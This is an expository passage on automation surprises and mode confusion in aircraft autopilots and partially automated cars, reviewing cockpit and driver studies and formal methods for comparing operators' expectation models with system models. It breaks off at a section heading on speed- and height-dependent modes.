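# Formal methods for finding mismatches between autonomous systems and what their operators expect

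## Why operators are surprised by systems that work as designed

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expected. This can happen even when nothing has broken, because an autopilot or a car's driving assistant can do exactly what its engineers designed it to do while its operator expects something else. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began to collect such cases from airline cockpits in the 1980s. Computer scientists joined them in the 1990s and brought formal methods, which are mathematically precise languages for describing a system and techniques for checking what the description implies.

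"Operator" here means anyone who relies on expectations about the system to supervise it or answer for it. This includes pilots, drivers, and remote supervisors of driverless vehicles. Regulators fit this definition less well because they never touch the controls, but they also have expectations about what the system must and must not do, which the system can violate.

### A car that stops steering

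A hypothetical car has what SAE International, an engineering body, calls partial driving automation. This is Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). The system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, but not both.

A driver presses a button at 80 km/h and the car begins to steer and hold its speed. A few kilometres on, the road has new asphalt with no lane lines yet. The camera can no longer detect the lane, so the steering assistance turns off and a small dashboard symbol changes from green to grey, but the speed control stays on. Because the car is still holding a steady 80, the driver assumes that everything is still working and doesn't steer when the road bends, so the car goes straight on.

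The car has changed mode. A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to a given input, so the car may turn the wheel at a bend in one mode but not in the other. The driver's mental model, the set of beliefs about how the system works that she uses to predict its behavior, includes only two settings, on and off. Since the car is plainly not off, she concludes that it is on. This is mode confusion, an automation surprise that arises because the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes.

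Real cars come close to this. In *Pilot Assist*, a page of owner's instructions, Volvo Cars warns that the function switches off automatically and resumes without prior notice. When the camera cannot make out the lane markings, the steering assistance pauses while the "speed and distance warning functions" stay active, though these warnings are not quite the same as speed control. The driver can also separate steering from speed control by pressing a steering-wheel button that turns Pilot Assist off and leaves adaptive cruise control running, according to Volvo Cars' *Deactivating and putting Pilot Assist in standby mode*. In a related system, the steering wheel may vibrate slightly when the steering assistance drops out, according to Polestar's *Pilot Assist*.

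### Wrong about the mode, the next step or the ability

Mode confusion is only one kind of mismatch between what an operator expects and what a system does. An operator can also know the current mode but mispredict what comes next, or be right about both and still expect something that the system cannot do in any mode.

In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe a case of mode confusion that happened to Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, while he was driving. He set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow, rainy traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed and the car accelerated into an intersection, which was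 empty. Andre and Degani concluded that even a perfect understanding of the system would not have saved him, because the switches look the same whether the cruise control is on with no speed set or engaged and overridden by the driver's foot. A driver who doesn't remember which state it is in cannot tell whether the car will coast or accelerate.

In an Airbus A320 incident described by Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000) in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, the pilots knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not foresee what it would do next. They were descending steeply towards the runway at a vertical speed they had chosen. Following Airbus's advice, they had set the altitude selector to the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, which was above them. They extended the flaps too early, which lowered the maximum permitted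 speed below the aircraft's current speed. An automatic protection then switched the autopilot to a mode that heads for the selected altitude, and the aircraft started to climb. This happened several times in airline service, and Airbus later offered a redesign in which the autopilot keeps its mode and makes the descent less steep instead. Failing to foresee a mode switch can also lead to mode confusion, if the pilot then misses the change on the display.

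An operator can know which mode a system is in and still be wrong about what it can do. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing" the car's path. Nobody can now establish what the driver expected, but the Board found that the design had permitted him to over-rely on the automation. If he expected the car to brake, a better mode display would not have corrected him, because he would have been right about the mode. An analyst will also miss this sort of error if the model covers only buttons and modes and leaves out the car's surroundings, such as crossing trucks.

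### Neither a fault nor a lapse

A malfunction is a departure from the specification, which is a precise statement of how a system must or may behave. If a loose camera cable makes the automatic steering drop out on a freshly painted motorway, a mechanic can fix it. If the steering drops out on a stretch with no lane markings, as its specification allows, there is no fault to repair. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists "performed as designed" among designers' stock replies to cockpit incidents, a reply that can be true without explaining the surprise.

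Inattention is also a separate problem. A driver who knows that the steering cuts out on unmarked roads, but misses it because he is reading a text message, has the right mental model and isn't using it. An analyst can test for this by imagining a fully attentive driver with the same beliefs and displays. If that driver would also get it wrong, the problem is a mismatch among the beliefs, the displays and the system. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* places mode errors in this category because they require both a user who loses track of the configuration and a machine that treats the same input differently in different configurations.

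Applying the test takes judgment. In a simulator study reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the approach. On the main display, which the pilots were already looking at, the only sign was that some indications vanished. A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument, and some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong. Sarter and Woods blamed the display, because a missing symbol is a poor way to announce a problem, though the delay could also be put down to inattention. Andre and Degani went further, ruling that an operator should never need to remember anything the display could show. Under that rule, Degani's ten miles of forgetting count as a flaw in the car. Drawing the line there is the analyst's choice, and a reasonable one for a device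 that people use when they are bored and tired.

### The cockpit studies

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits her observation. Researchers could watch this happen in the electronic airliner cockpits of the 1980s. In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots that Earl Wiener published in 1989, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

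Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out what the surprises were, and received 135 replies. The replies are useful as a catalogue of surprises but do not show how often they happen, because so few pilots responded and those who had been surprised may well have been more likely to reply. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Thirty-eight concerned the logic the flight computer used to calculate a climb or descent, which pilots could not picture and therefore could not anticipate.

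Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long flight in a 737-300 trainer, with events chosen to expose these gaps. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, but the pilots did far worse in unusual situations. When asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust and, below 64 knots, pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot has pulled them back. The other four gave the right answer at once, though one of them thought of it as standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it. The 80 per cent figure can't be read as an error rate for real takeoffs, because the pilots were volunteers, six were still finishing their training on the aircraft, and they described the procedure rather than carrying it out. Some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand.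 The result is still decent evidence that people can operate a system competently for years with a wrong model of it, because routine operation never tests the part that is wrong.

Many in the car industry hope that drivers will learn the system by using it. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, cites research in which mental models grow more accurate with use. The evidence from cockpits is more mixed. When pilots used the flight computer's navigation mode to join a radio course leading away from a beacon, all six trainees struggled, and so did half of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods's explanation for the limits of practice is that people learn from a surprise only if the display shows what the automation did, and often it does not.

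By 1998 Woods and Sarter had concluded that the risk of surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing is weak. All three conditions hold on the unpainted road. Woods and Sarter also found that crews mostly detected a surprise from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, which can leave little time to recover. They added that in most cases nothing serious followed.

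### From questionnaires to search

Questionnaires and simulator sessions require an aircraft, or at least a prototype or simulator, and by the time one has been built, changes are expensive. Crow and colleagues describe how two research communities converged on a way to avoid this problem. Human-factors researchers had begun to draw automation as diagrams of states and the changes between them. Computer scientists used nearly the same diagrams to verify hardware, and had programs that could search them. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, observed that a pilot's mental model can also be drawn this way, so a program can compare it with the design. They tried this on an MD-88 autopilot that had surprised a crew in a simulator.

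The diagrams are transition systems, which describe behaviour as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. The made-up car has four states and five events. If a row does not list an event, that event leaves the car in the same state.

| State | Who steers | Who controls speed | What leads out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Driver | Power button → Assist |
| Assist | Car | Car | Lines fade → Speed only; brake → Standby; power button → Off |
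| Speed only | Driver | Car | Lines return → Assist; brake → Standby; power button → Off |
| Standby | Driver | Driver | Resume button → Assist; power button → Off |

The next step is to write a specification. A plausible one is that the car stops steering only when the driver presses the brake or the power button. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for violations of a stated property like this one. The program starts in Off, tries every event, records which states it reaches, and repeats the process from each of those. Here it soon reaches Assist, tries "lines fade", and finds that the steering has stopped without any action by the driver. It returns a counterexample, the sequence of events that leads to the violation: power button, lines fade. This may not surprise a driver who has heeded Volvo's warning, in which case it would be a false alarm, meaning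 a reported mismatch that cannot occur in the real system or that no real operator would experience.

Tests with people cannot cover as many sequences of events as a model checker can. Five possible events can form nearly ten million different sequences of ten (5¹⁰ = 9,765,625), and no one will drive them all. A simulator does not solve this problem because, as Crow and colleagues point out, someone still has to choose the scenarios to run and know what to look for. The model checker covers every sequence, of any length, by checking each combination of state and event. With four states and five events, there are only 20 combinations.

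But the search covers only the table, which leaves out curves, rain and how long a driver takes to notice a grey symbol. The table also contains a mistake. Someone who brakes on the unpainted stretch and then presses "resume" goes straight to Assist, although there are no lines to follow, and a checker given only the specification above would not detect this. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe this as a weakness of all formal verification, since an invalid model can produce problems that the real system does not have and hide ones that it does. Adding detail is the natural remedy, but it quickly multiplies the number of states. Twenty more on-or-off details, if they vary independently, turn four states into more than four million, a growth known as state explosion. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend exhaustive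 analysis as a supplement to experiments with people. An experiment can show that drivers overlook a grey symbol, while the search can find a sequence of events that nobody thought to try.

An analyst first describes what the operator expects in an expectation model, which is a formal description of a plausible mental model or of an overseer's requirement. The analyst then describes what the automation does in a system model. Comparing the two models, by exhaustive search or by checking rules, reveals the mismatches, which are situations where the models differ on what happens next or what is allowed. The analyst then measures how serious each mismatch is, since some are harmless and others put a car into an intersection. The last step is to correct the mismatches by changing the system, its displays or the operator's training.

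## Writing down what the operator expects

Writing the expectation model is the first step of the comparison and the weakest. An engineer can inspect the software to see what a car does when the lane lines fade, but cannot directly inspect what the driver expects. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, conceded that there is no direct way to get at a mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, called extracting one from an individual "notoriously difficult and expensive". People also learn and forget, and during a task they use only the knowledge they consider relevant, so a description that fits a driver one day may not fit her a few days later.

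They all thought the step was worth taking anyway, because the analyst is looking for design flaws and doesn't need to describe any one person's psychology. A plausible model can expose a surprise that some driver will meet, even if no driver holds exactly that model. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, Rushby went further and argued that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could fit it. If he is right, the exact model hardly matters, since any sensible one will conflict with the system. But this argument applies better to cockpits than to cars. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft, while drivers mostly teach themselves. Researchers have found that many drivers hold specific false beliefs that one sentence would correct, so for cars the analyst has to find out what those beliefs are.

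### Where the expectations come from

The source that takes the least work is the manual or the training course. The text already exists, anyone can check the analyst's reading of it, and parts of it are already nearly a transition table. For example, Volvo's warning that the steering pauses when the camera loses the lane markings gives one row. The resulting model describes an operator who has read and remembers everything in the text. A mismatch found this way is serious, because behaviour that would surprise this operator would very likely surprise real drivers too. Finding no mismatch is much weaker evidence about real drivers, since many never open the manual. Rushby also suggested using the comparison to check the manual itself, in which case the mismatches are mistakes in the text.

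Experts are another source of models, though a study by Javaux for Airbus suggests that proposing suitable ones is less easy for them than Rushby expected. Javaux asked seven instructors and test pilots about the 268 possible mode transitions of the A340 autopilot. For each condition on a transition, they rated how much safety would suffer if the pilot did not know about it, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Crow and colleagues describe using a cut-off of 2.5 on the average ratings to decide which conditions go into the model. For engaging both autopilots at once, the model keeps the two buttons, the approach mode and the permitted speed range, and drops the limits on pitch and bank, which averaged about 1.5. The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. They relied on recalling incidents and difficult cases, so they were likely to miss surprises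 that nobody had yet met. The analyst also wants to know what pilots believe, but the experts were answering a slightly different question about what a pilot needs to know.

Interviews and questionnaires ask operators directly, so the results depend heavily on who agrees to talk and what the interviewer asks. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of its more capable Full Self-Driving system. Recruiters found them mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen the users of the test version partly by their safety scores. These drivers probably understood their cars better than most. The open questions dealt largely with trust and feelings of safety, and an answer such as "I felt unsafe in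 the rain" is hard to turn into a state-machine transition. Buchner and Funke, in *Finite-state Automata*, pointed out that the state-machine format suggests more systematic ways to test what people know. For example, an interviewer can name a state and an event and ask what comes next. But people will answer such questions about situations they have never thought about, and an answer made up on the spot may have no influence on how they drive.

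Watching people avoids this, because it reveals beliefs they act on. But one action can fit several beliefs. A driver who keeps her hands on the wheel in a hands-free mode may think she has to steer, may distrust the car, or may just be doing it out of habit. Researchers therefore often ask drivers to think aloud while they drive.

An analyst can write down some expectations without consulting operators. Crow and colleagues wrote down one of these, that the autopilot will never switch itself to a climb mode during a descent, and a model checker found the A320 incident from it. A more general expectation is that the same action has the same effect. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, describes a button on the Boeing 737 that breaks this rule. The button normally makes the aircraft hold its altitude, whatever vertical mode it is in, but it does nothing when the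 approach mode is engaged. The pilot must disconnect the autopilot, switch off both flight directors (the displays that show steering guidance), re-engage the autopilot and press the button again. The designers made this exception because the aircraft is close to the ground. Taken literally, the rule also rules out every system with modes, since modes by definition change what an action does. An analyst can therefore find exceptions without talking to pilots, but still has to guess which ones they will accept. Traffic rules play a similar part for self-driving cars, but they are set by an authority.

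### The parts that people drop

Even an operator who started out knowing the manual perfectly would not retain all of it. Denis Javaux, a work psychologist at the University of Liège, and P. G. Polson proposed that mental models have a predictable structure because people unconsciously simplify away the parts they rarely use. In the subtitle of *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002), Javaux attributes this to implicit learning, which happens without any intention to learn.

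For example, Javaux's account makes the mistake that Sarter and Woods's pilots made in the low-speed aborted takeoff look almost inevitable. Simulator training usually covers aborts at high speed, where the danger is running off the end of the runway. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disengages the autothrottle. At lower speeds pilots have to disengage it separately, and most of Sarter and Woods's pilots left out that step. Someone who has practised only high-speed aborts learns that pulling the levers back brings the thrust to idle, but not that this depends on speed. Javaux reported that his predictions agreed strongly with what pilots do in operation, but he was partly explaining errors that Sarter and Woods had already published, which makes agreement easier to get.

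Cars have conditions of the same kind. According to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's hands-free system stops responding to stationary objects when the car is traveling above 62 mph, to avoid braking for bridges and road signs. Other systems, such as emergency braking, are left to handle stationary objects at those speeds. A driver who has often felt the car brake for stopped traffic in town could easily come to expect it to do so at any speed.

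Rushby suggested applying this simplification to training material before comparing it with the system. The analyst writes out the manual as a transition table, estimates how often an ordinary operator meets each transition and condition, deletes those below some threshold, and compares the rest with the system model. For the made-up car, suppose a driver who keeps to good motorways presses the power button twice a day and meets faded lines twice a year. The analyst deletes the row "lines fade → Speed only", and the Speed only state with it, because no other event leads there. Off, Assist and Standby remain, and in this model only the brake or the power button ends the steering. The search will now find the unpainted road, where the system is in Speed only and the driver's model is still in Assist. This is the same expectation as the specification in the earlier example, but now there is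 a reason to think a real driver might hold it.

Crow and colleagues did this with the A320. They left the automatic switch from descent to climb out of the pilot's model, since pilots hardly ever encounter it, and the model checker returned the known incident. They called the result predictable, and it is: if you delete a transition from one of two matching models, they will differ at that transition. All the information is in the choice of what to delete. An analyst who wants to find something new should therefore take the frequencies from driving records and fix the threshold in advance, instead of working backwards from an accident. Frequency can't be the whole story either, as one bad fright presumably teaches more than a hundred uneventful trips. (Programs can also compute the smallest model that an operator needs, but it may look nothing like the one she has.)

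### What studies of drivers found

Before launching its hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, in 2021, Ford studied how drivers understood such systems. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, published by The Wall Street Journal in 2026, reported some of the results from unredacted company documents. In June 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. Drivers are supposed to steer the car back if the automatic steering lets it veer out of its lane, but one in four believed the car would do this itself. Eighty per cent missed the first flashing green light telling them to take the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. In 2019 Ford tested its own system, still in development, on Highway 101 in California, and 60 per cent of drivers held the same false belief.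 More than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance to the car ahead. When a simulated event required drivers to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts.

Only the belief about steering back can go straight into an expectation model, because a missed light is a matter of attention and a wrong button is often a matter of layout. Ford told the newspaper that it had since refined the graphics and messages, and that in pre-launch testing nearly all subjects understood the "critical components" after a single drive. This could be consistent with the 60 per cent, depending on what Ford counted as critical and whether it asked before or after the improvements. General Motors objected that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology. That objection is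 fair, but some drivers are still new to the technology, and the results are evidence about what newcomers assume.

Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, lent a Tesla Model S to ten Iowa commuters for a working week each and interviewed nine of them afterwards. All ten already drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and none had used Autopilot. They had two training sessions in operating the car and were told to use Autopilot only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. The interviewers asked "What does the car do if..." about twelve situations. The training had not covered these situations, and the drivers had not encountered most of them.

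Eight of the nine drivers knew that they should not use the system on icy roads, but only two correctly said that in the city the car would not react to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Two did not know, four thought it could handle all three, and one thought it could handle roundabouts and red lights but not intersections. Five of the nine therefore expected the car to stop at a red light. Salehi and colleagues warned against drawing statistics from so few people, and added that an answer in an interview does not directly predict behaviour. These drivers were, if anything, better prepared than most buyers. The test car had version 2 of Tesla's enhanced Autopilot, and Tesla's later test software made turns at intersections, so a belief that was false of one car may be closer to the truth for the next. An expectation model therefore needs to specify a software version, as a system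 model does.

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed and questioned 16 people who each drove a modified Volvo near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The car had an ordinary Level 2 system and what appeared to be a Level 3 system, which would drive by itself on certain stretches and let participants stop supervising until prompted to take over. A human driver hidden in the back simulated the Level 3 system. Each participant used two dashboard displays in random order. One had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study, and the researchers had designed the other to be clearer. They explained the Level 2 and Level 3 systems to every participant before the drive.

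Novakazi and colleagues counted 64 errors, 31 with the old display and 33 with the clearer one. In 37 cases a driver did something the situation did not call for, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. One participant had read that such systems work well in the city. Another 25 cases were mode confusion, and in two a driver failed to take over properly. The researchers concluded that preconceptions were a major cause of the errors and that a better display alone could not prevent them.

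The first half of this deserves some caution, because the researchers' scheme for classifying errors had no place for a fault in the display. They assigned every error to one of four sources, all in the driver's head: the driver's idea of what the system is for, anticipations picked up from media and friends, experience with earlier systems, and trust in particular driving situations. They put 24 of the 25 mode confusions under "purpose of the system", which covers any driver who could not tell what the two systems were for. A better display might have helped some of those drivers. The even split between displays is also weak evidence, because only five people produced all 37 inappropriate actions. However, these errors did persist after a careful briefing and a redesign, so an analyst who assumes that drivers believe what someone has just told them will get the expectation model wrong.

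### Turning a finding into a transition

To use a finding, the analyst rewrites it as a state, an event and what follows.

| State and event | What some drivers expected next | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Steering assistance on; car veers out of its lane (Ford, 2019) | The car steers itself back | Nothing, until the driver steers |
| Level 3 on and requesting a takeover; driver grips the wheel (Novakazi and colleagues) | The car accepts the grip and keeps driving | The request stays until the driver presses two buttons |
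| Autopilot on; red light ahead (Salehi and colleagues) | The car stops | No reaction to the light |

To add Ford's finding to the made-up car, the analyst also needs to model the car's position, which can be "in lane" or "drifting". In the system model, a car that is in Assist and drifting returns to its lane only after the event "driver steers". In the expectation model, it also returns without any event from the driver. The search then finds a short counterexample in which the car drifts, the driver does nothing, and the two models give different positions for the car. The 60 per cent figure is a reason to include the row, and it matters again when somebody judges how serious the mismatch is, but it is not part of the model.

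In the case of the takeover request, the drivers' model was missing a state. The drivers mistook the request for a reminder to put their hands on the wheel properly, so their model has one state where the system has two, "reminder" and "takeover requested". The analyst merges the two states and gives the merged state the reminder's exit transition.

### Machines, formulas, tasks and minds

State machines suit beliefs of this kind, but some researchers have instead written expectations as formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. G means "always", F means "at some later time", and p U q means that p stays true until q happens, and that q does happen. Rushby doubted that this language was expressive enough. In his example, a pilot arms altitude capture, the setting that makes a climb end at a selected altitude. She expects the aircraft to reach that altitude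 and hold it, provided she does not disarm the capture first. He wrote that this proviso is "not easily stated in temporal logic".

It is worth trying. Without the proviso, the expectation is

G(arm → F hold)

which is too strong, since a pilot who changes her mind and disarms the capture would violate it. Adding "no disarming until the altitude is held" gives

G(arm → (¬disarm U hold))

and this is worse, because it forbids her to change her mind. The disarming has to go on the other side of the "until":

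G(arm → (capture in force U (altitude reached ∨ disarm)))

Once the pilot arms the capture, it stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or she disarms it. But U requires one of these two endings to occur, so an aircraft that never reaches the selected altitude violates the formula even if the capture is still armed. "Weak until", written W, removes this requirement, because p W q is also true if p stays true forever. With W in place of U, the one-line formula matches the expectation. The change also resolves Rushby's other complaint, that the analyst would have to model the physics of climbing, because the formula can now hold whether or not the aircraft ever reaches the altitude.

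So Rushby's claim is too strong for this example. His claim is more plausible when a single button alternately arms and disarms the capture, as in his model of the autopilot. The formula must then distinguish an arming press from a disarming one, which depends on whether the number of earlier presses was even or odd. Standard temporal logic cannot express this from the presses alone, so the analyst has to add a variable that flips with every press, which is a state machine with two states. A mental model with several such variables becomes a list of formulas that contains a state machine, and a pilot or instructor will find it harder to check than a diagram.

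Rushby also argued from psychology that the idea of mental models arose because deductive rules described human thinking badly. This is weak support here because he had already disclaimed any interest in psychological insight. In his lecture slides, *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4*, Rushby (2016) noted that researchers still disagreed about whether mental models are state machines, stimulus-and-response rules, or both. In practice, formulas seem fine for single expectations, while state machines seem better for beliefs that depend on earlier events.

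A task model describes what the operator does, whereas the other two describe what she thinks the machine will do. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, developed a notation for task models called the Enhanced Operator Function Model. It breaks activities down into smaller activities and finally into single actions, and specifies whether these must come in order or may overlap. A translator turns the result into input for a model checker. For a car with cruise control, Bolton modelled three driver activities: keeping a desired speed, avoiding merging traffic and responding to a traffic light. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, kept the task model separate from the models of the operator's mission, the interface, the device and the surroundings,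 so an analyst can change one model without changing the others.

The search can then establish whether someone who follows the procedure reaches a safe state. Bolton's program can also insert errors from psychologists' catalogues to show what happens when someone does not follow it. For the 737's autothrottle, the search would show that the procedure "pull the levers back and let go" fails below 64 knots, without assuming anything about what the pilot believes. This is convenient for manuals, which consist largely of procedures. But if a driver does the right thing because of a false belief, a task model will not reveal that belief until some procedure depends on it.

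Cognitive models also represent attention and memory. Rushby admitted that his state machines could not deal with an operator who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too much to attend to, and he pointed to other researchers who were applying formal methods to such problems. Ford's missed green light is a problem of this kind. Each further assumption about the mind needs its own evidence, though, and adds states to the search, so it makes sense to start with a state machine and add a cognitive model only where people had the right belief and still missed the change. Rushby also had a simpler substitute, a rule that can flip the operator's belief at any moment, which represents forgetfulness without explaining it.

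### Bad models, and why one is not enough

Some bad expectation models are easy to spot because they produce mismatches during routine use, when most operators aren't surprised. If the search finds a mismatch the first time the driver presses the power button, the analyst has most likely described the driver's expectations incorrectly.

The opposite fault is harder to notice because it produces no mismatches. A model copied from the design documents will agree with the system by construction, and so will a model in which anything might happen next. Bredereke and Lankenau allow for operators who know that they don't know what the system will do, and in that case count either outcome as unsurprising. This is right about surprise, but it doesn't justify a design that leaves operators unsure, as two Tesla drivers were about whether the car would stop for a red light. One precaution is to check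 the model against a surprise that operators have actually reported. If a model of 737 pilots produces no mismatch for the low-speed abort, it includes knowledge that the pilots did not have.

The analyst can also use a counterexample to test the expectation model, by describing the sequence of events to operators who had no part in building the model, stopping before the last step and asking what happens next. If none of them gives the model's answer, the mismatch is probably a false alarm and the row needs correcting. If some do, the model has correctly predicted what people it was not built from expect, which is about the best evidence there can be for an expectation model.

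Operators differ in what they expect. In the Gothenburg study, some drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while Level 3 was on, and others took Level 2 for a hands-free system. A model that averaged the two would describe neither group and might well show no mismatch. The analyst needs a separate model for each belief that recurs, and should record which models produce which mismatches. The number of models grows quickly, since five independent yes-or-no beliefs already allow 32 combinations. A computer can easily search 32 small models, but someone has to read the results, so it is better to model only combinations that real people have shown.

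Almost any list of models should include one of the operator's previous machine. Rushby proposed checking a mental model of the A320 against the A340 to find what pilots would need to relearn. All 16 drivers in Gothenburg had previously driven cars with adaptive cruise control, and Novakazi and colleagues traced 13 of the 64 errors to such experience. The analyst can start building this model from the old car's manual before interviewing anyone.

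## Building a model of what the system does

The system model should be easier to write than the expectation model, because engineers designed the machine and in principle someone can look up what it does. But the analyst often works outside the company that built it, with an owner's manual, a borrowed car and no source code. How far anyone can trust the finished model depends largely on whether the analyst built it from the source code, the manual or the car's observed behavior.

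### Documents, code and behaviour

Building a model from a design document, a manual or an international standard requires the least access to the system. The analyst reads off the states and events, as in the table for the made-up car, but the model will miss any difference between the document and the product. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) compared three cars with Tesla's documentation. At 70 mph, the cars should have prompted the driver to put a hand on the wheel after about 25 seconds of hands-free driving, but they took about 32. This difference doesn't affect a search that considers only the order of events, but it matters a great deal if the question is whether a driver can go half a minute without a reminder.

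An analyst who has the source code can build a model by keeping the variables that determine the mode and letting all other variables take any value. Usually only the manufacturer can do this. Some aviation companies generate the code from the design model, so checking the model also checks much of the product. Cofer, Whalen and Miller corrected 98 errors in early design models. By the end of the project, the product engineers were rerunning the checks after every design change.

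Code alone doesn't show how a car will behave on the road. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car with three functions. A planner draws the path, a safety function brakes hard if the car strays from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. On a tight turn next to a concrete barrier, the car couldn't turn quickly enough, so it strayed from its path and braked. At the lower speed it could turn the wheels even less, so it could get stuck in the middle of an intersection, stopping and starting. The cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths, and someone reading the code would have found nothing wrong with any of the three functions.

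If the analyst has neither documents nor code, automata learning can infer a state machine from behaviour alone. Most versions descend from Dana Angluin's L* algorithm. The learner resets the system, applies a sequence of events, records the responses and repeats this with other sequences. It treats two histories as leading to the same state if every continuation it has tried gives the same responses after both. In the made-up car, Off and Standby look alike, since the driver steers and controls the speed in both. The learner tells them apart by adding a press of the resume button to each history, which does nothing in Off but makes the car start steering in Standby.

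Once the results are consistent, the learner proposes a state machine. Angluin's algorithm assumes that something can tell the learner whether this machine is right. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) explain in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* that, in practice, the learner runs many random sequences on both the proposed machine and the real system, and uses any disagreement to correct the proposal. They applied this to a simulated driver, but the procedure is the same for a car.

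Random sequences can easily miss a rare state. In the Teslas, a driver who ignored three successive alerts lost automatic steering for the rest of the drive. Suppose the made-up car has a similar lockout that only one particular sequence of six events can trigger. With five possible events, a random sequence of six has a 1 in 15,625 (5⁶) chance of triggering it. A simulator can make that many attempts, but a test driver can't, especially since someone has to make the lane lines disappear on demand and reset the car every time. Recordings of ordinary driving are easier to get, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues point out that they may lack rare, safety-critical actions. The basic algorithm also assumes that the same events always produce the same response. Newer variants drop this assumption but have to repeat each sequence many times.

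### Allowing too much on purpose

Whatever source the model is built from, the real machine has far too many states to search, so the analyst leaves out detail, which is called abstraction. An analyst looking for mode confusion usually keeps the mode changes and drops exact speeds, heights and times. Crow and colleagues' model of the A320 autopilot included little more than whether the autopilot was commanding a climb or a descent.

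When a detail dropped from the model affects what the system does next, the model should allow every outcome the detail could have led to. The made-up car's table broke this rule by always sending "resume" to Assist. If the analyst doesn't know what the real car does on a road with no lines, the safe entry is "resume → Assist or Speed only".

For example, a driver may believe that "resume" always brings the steering back. This is always true in the original table, so the search finds no mismatch. If the real car brings back only the speed control on an unpainted road, the search has missed a dangerous one. The search finds it with the looser table, because every run of the real car is also a run of that model. For the same reason, a permissive model is safe for checking safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. If no run of the model violates the property, no run of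 the car can either. A permissive model is not safe for checking that something is possible, such as regaining control within two steps, because the path that the search finds may exist only in the model.

The looser table also produces false alarms. The first counterexample is "power button, brake, resume", after which the model can enter Speed only. On a well-marked road, the real car would have started steering again. The analyst removes this false alarm by refining the model, which means putting back just enough detail to rule it out. Here that detail is whether the camera can see lane lines, and it splits Standby into two states. "Resume" leads to Assist from the state where the lines are visible, and to Speed only from the other. Off needs the same split, because a driver can also press the power button on an unpainted road. The search then returns "power button, lines fade, brake,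 resume", which would surprise this driver. An analyst can start with a crude model and repeat this step until the remaining counterexamples look believable.

### When the mode depends on speed and height

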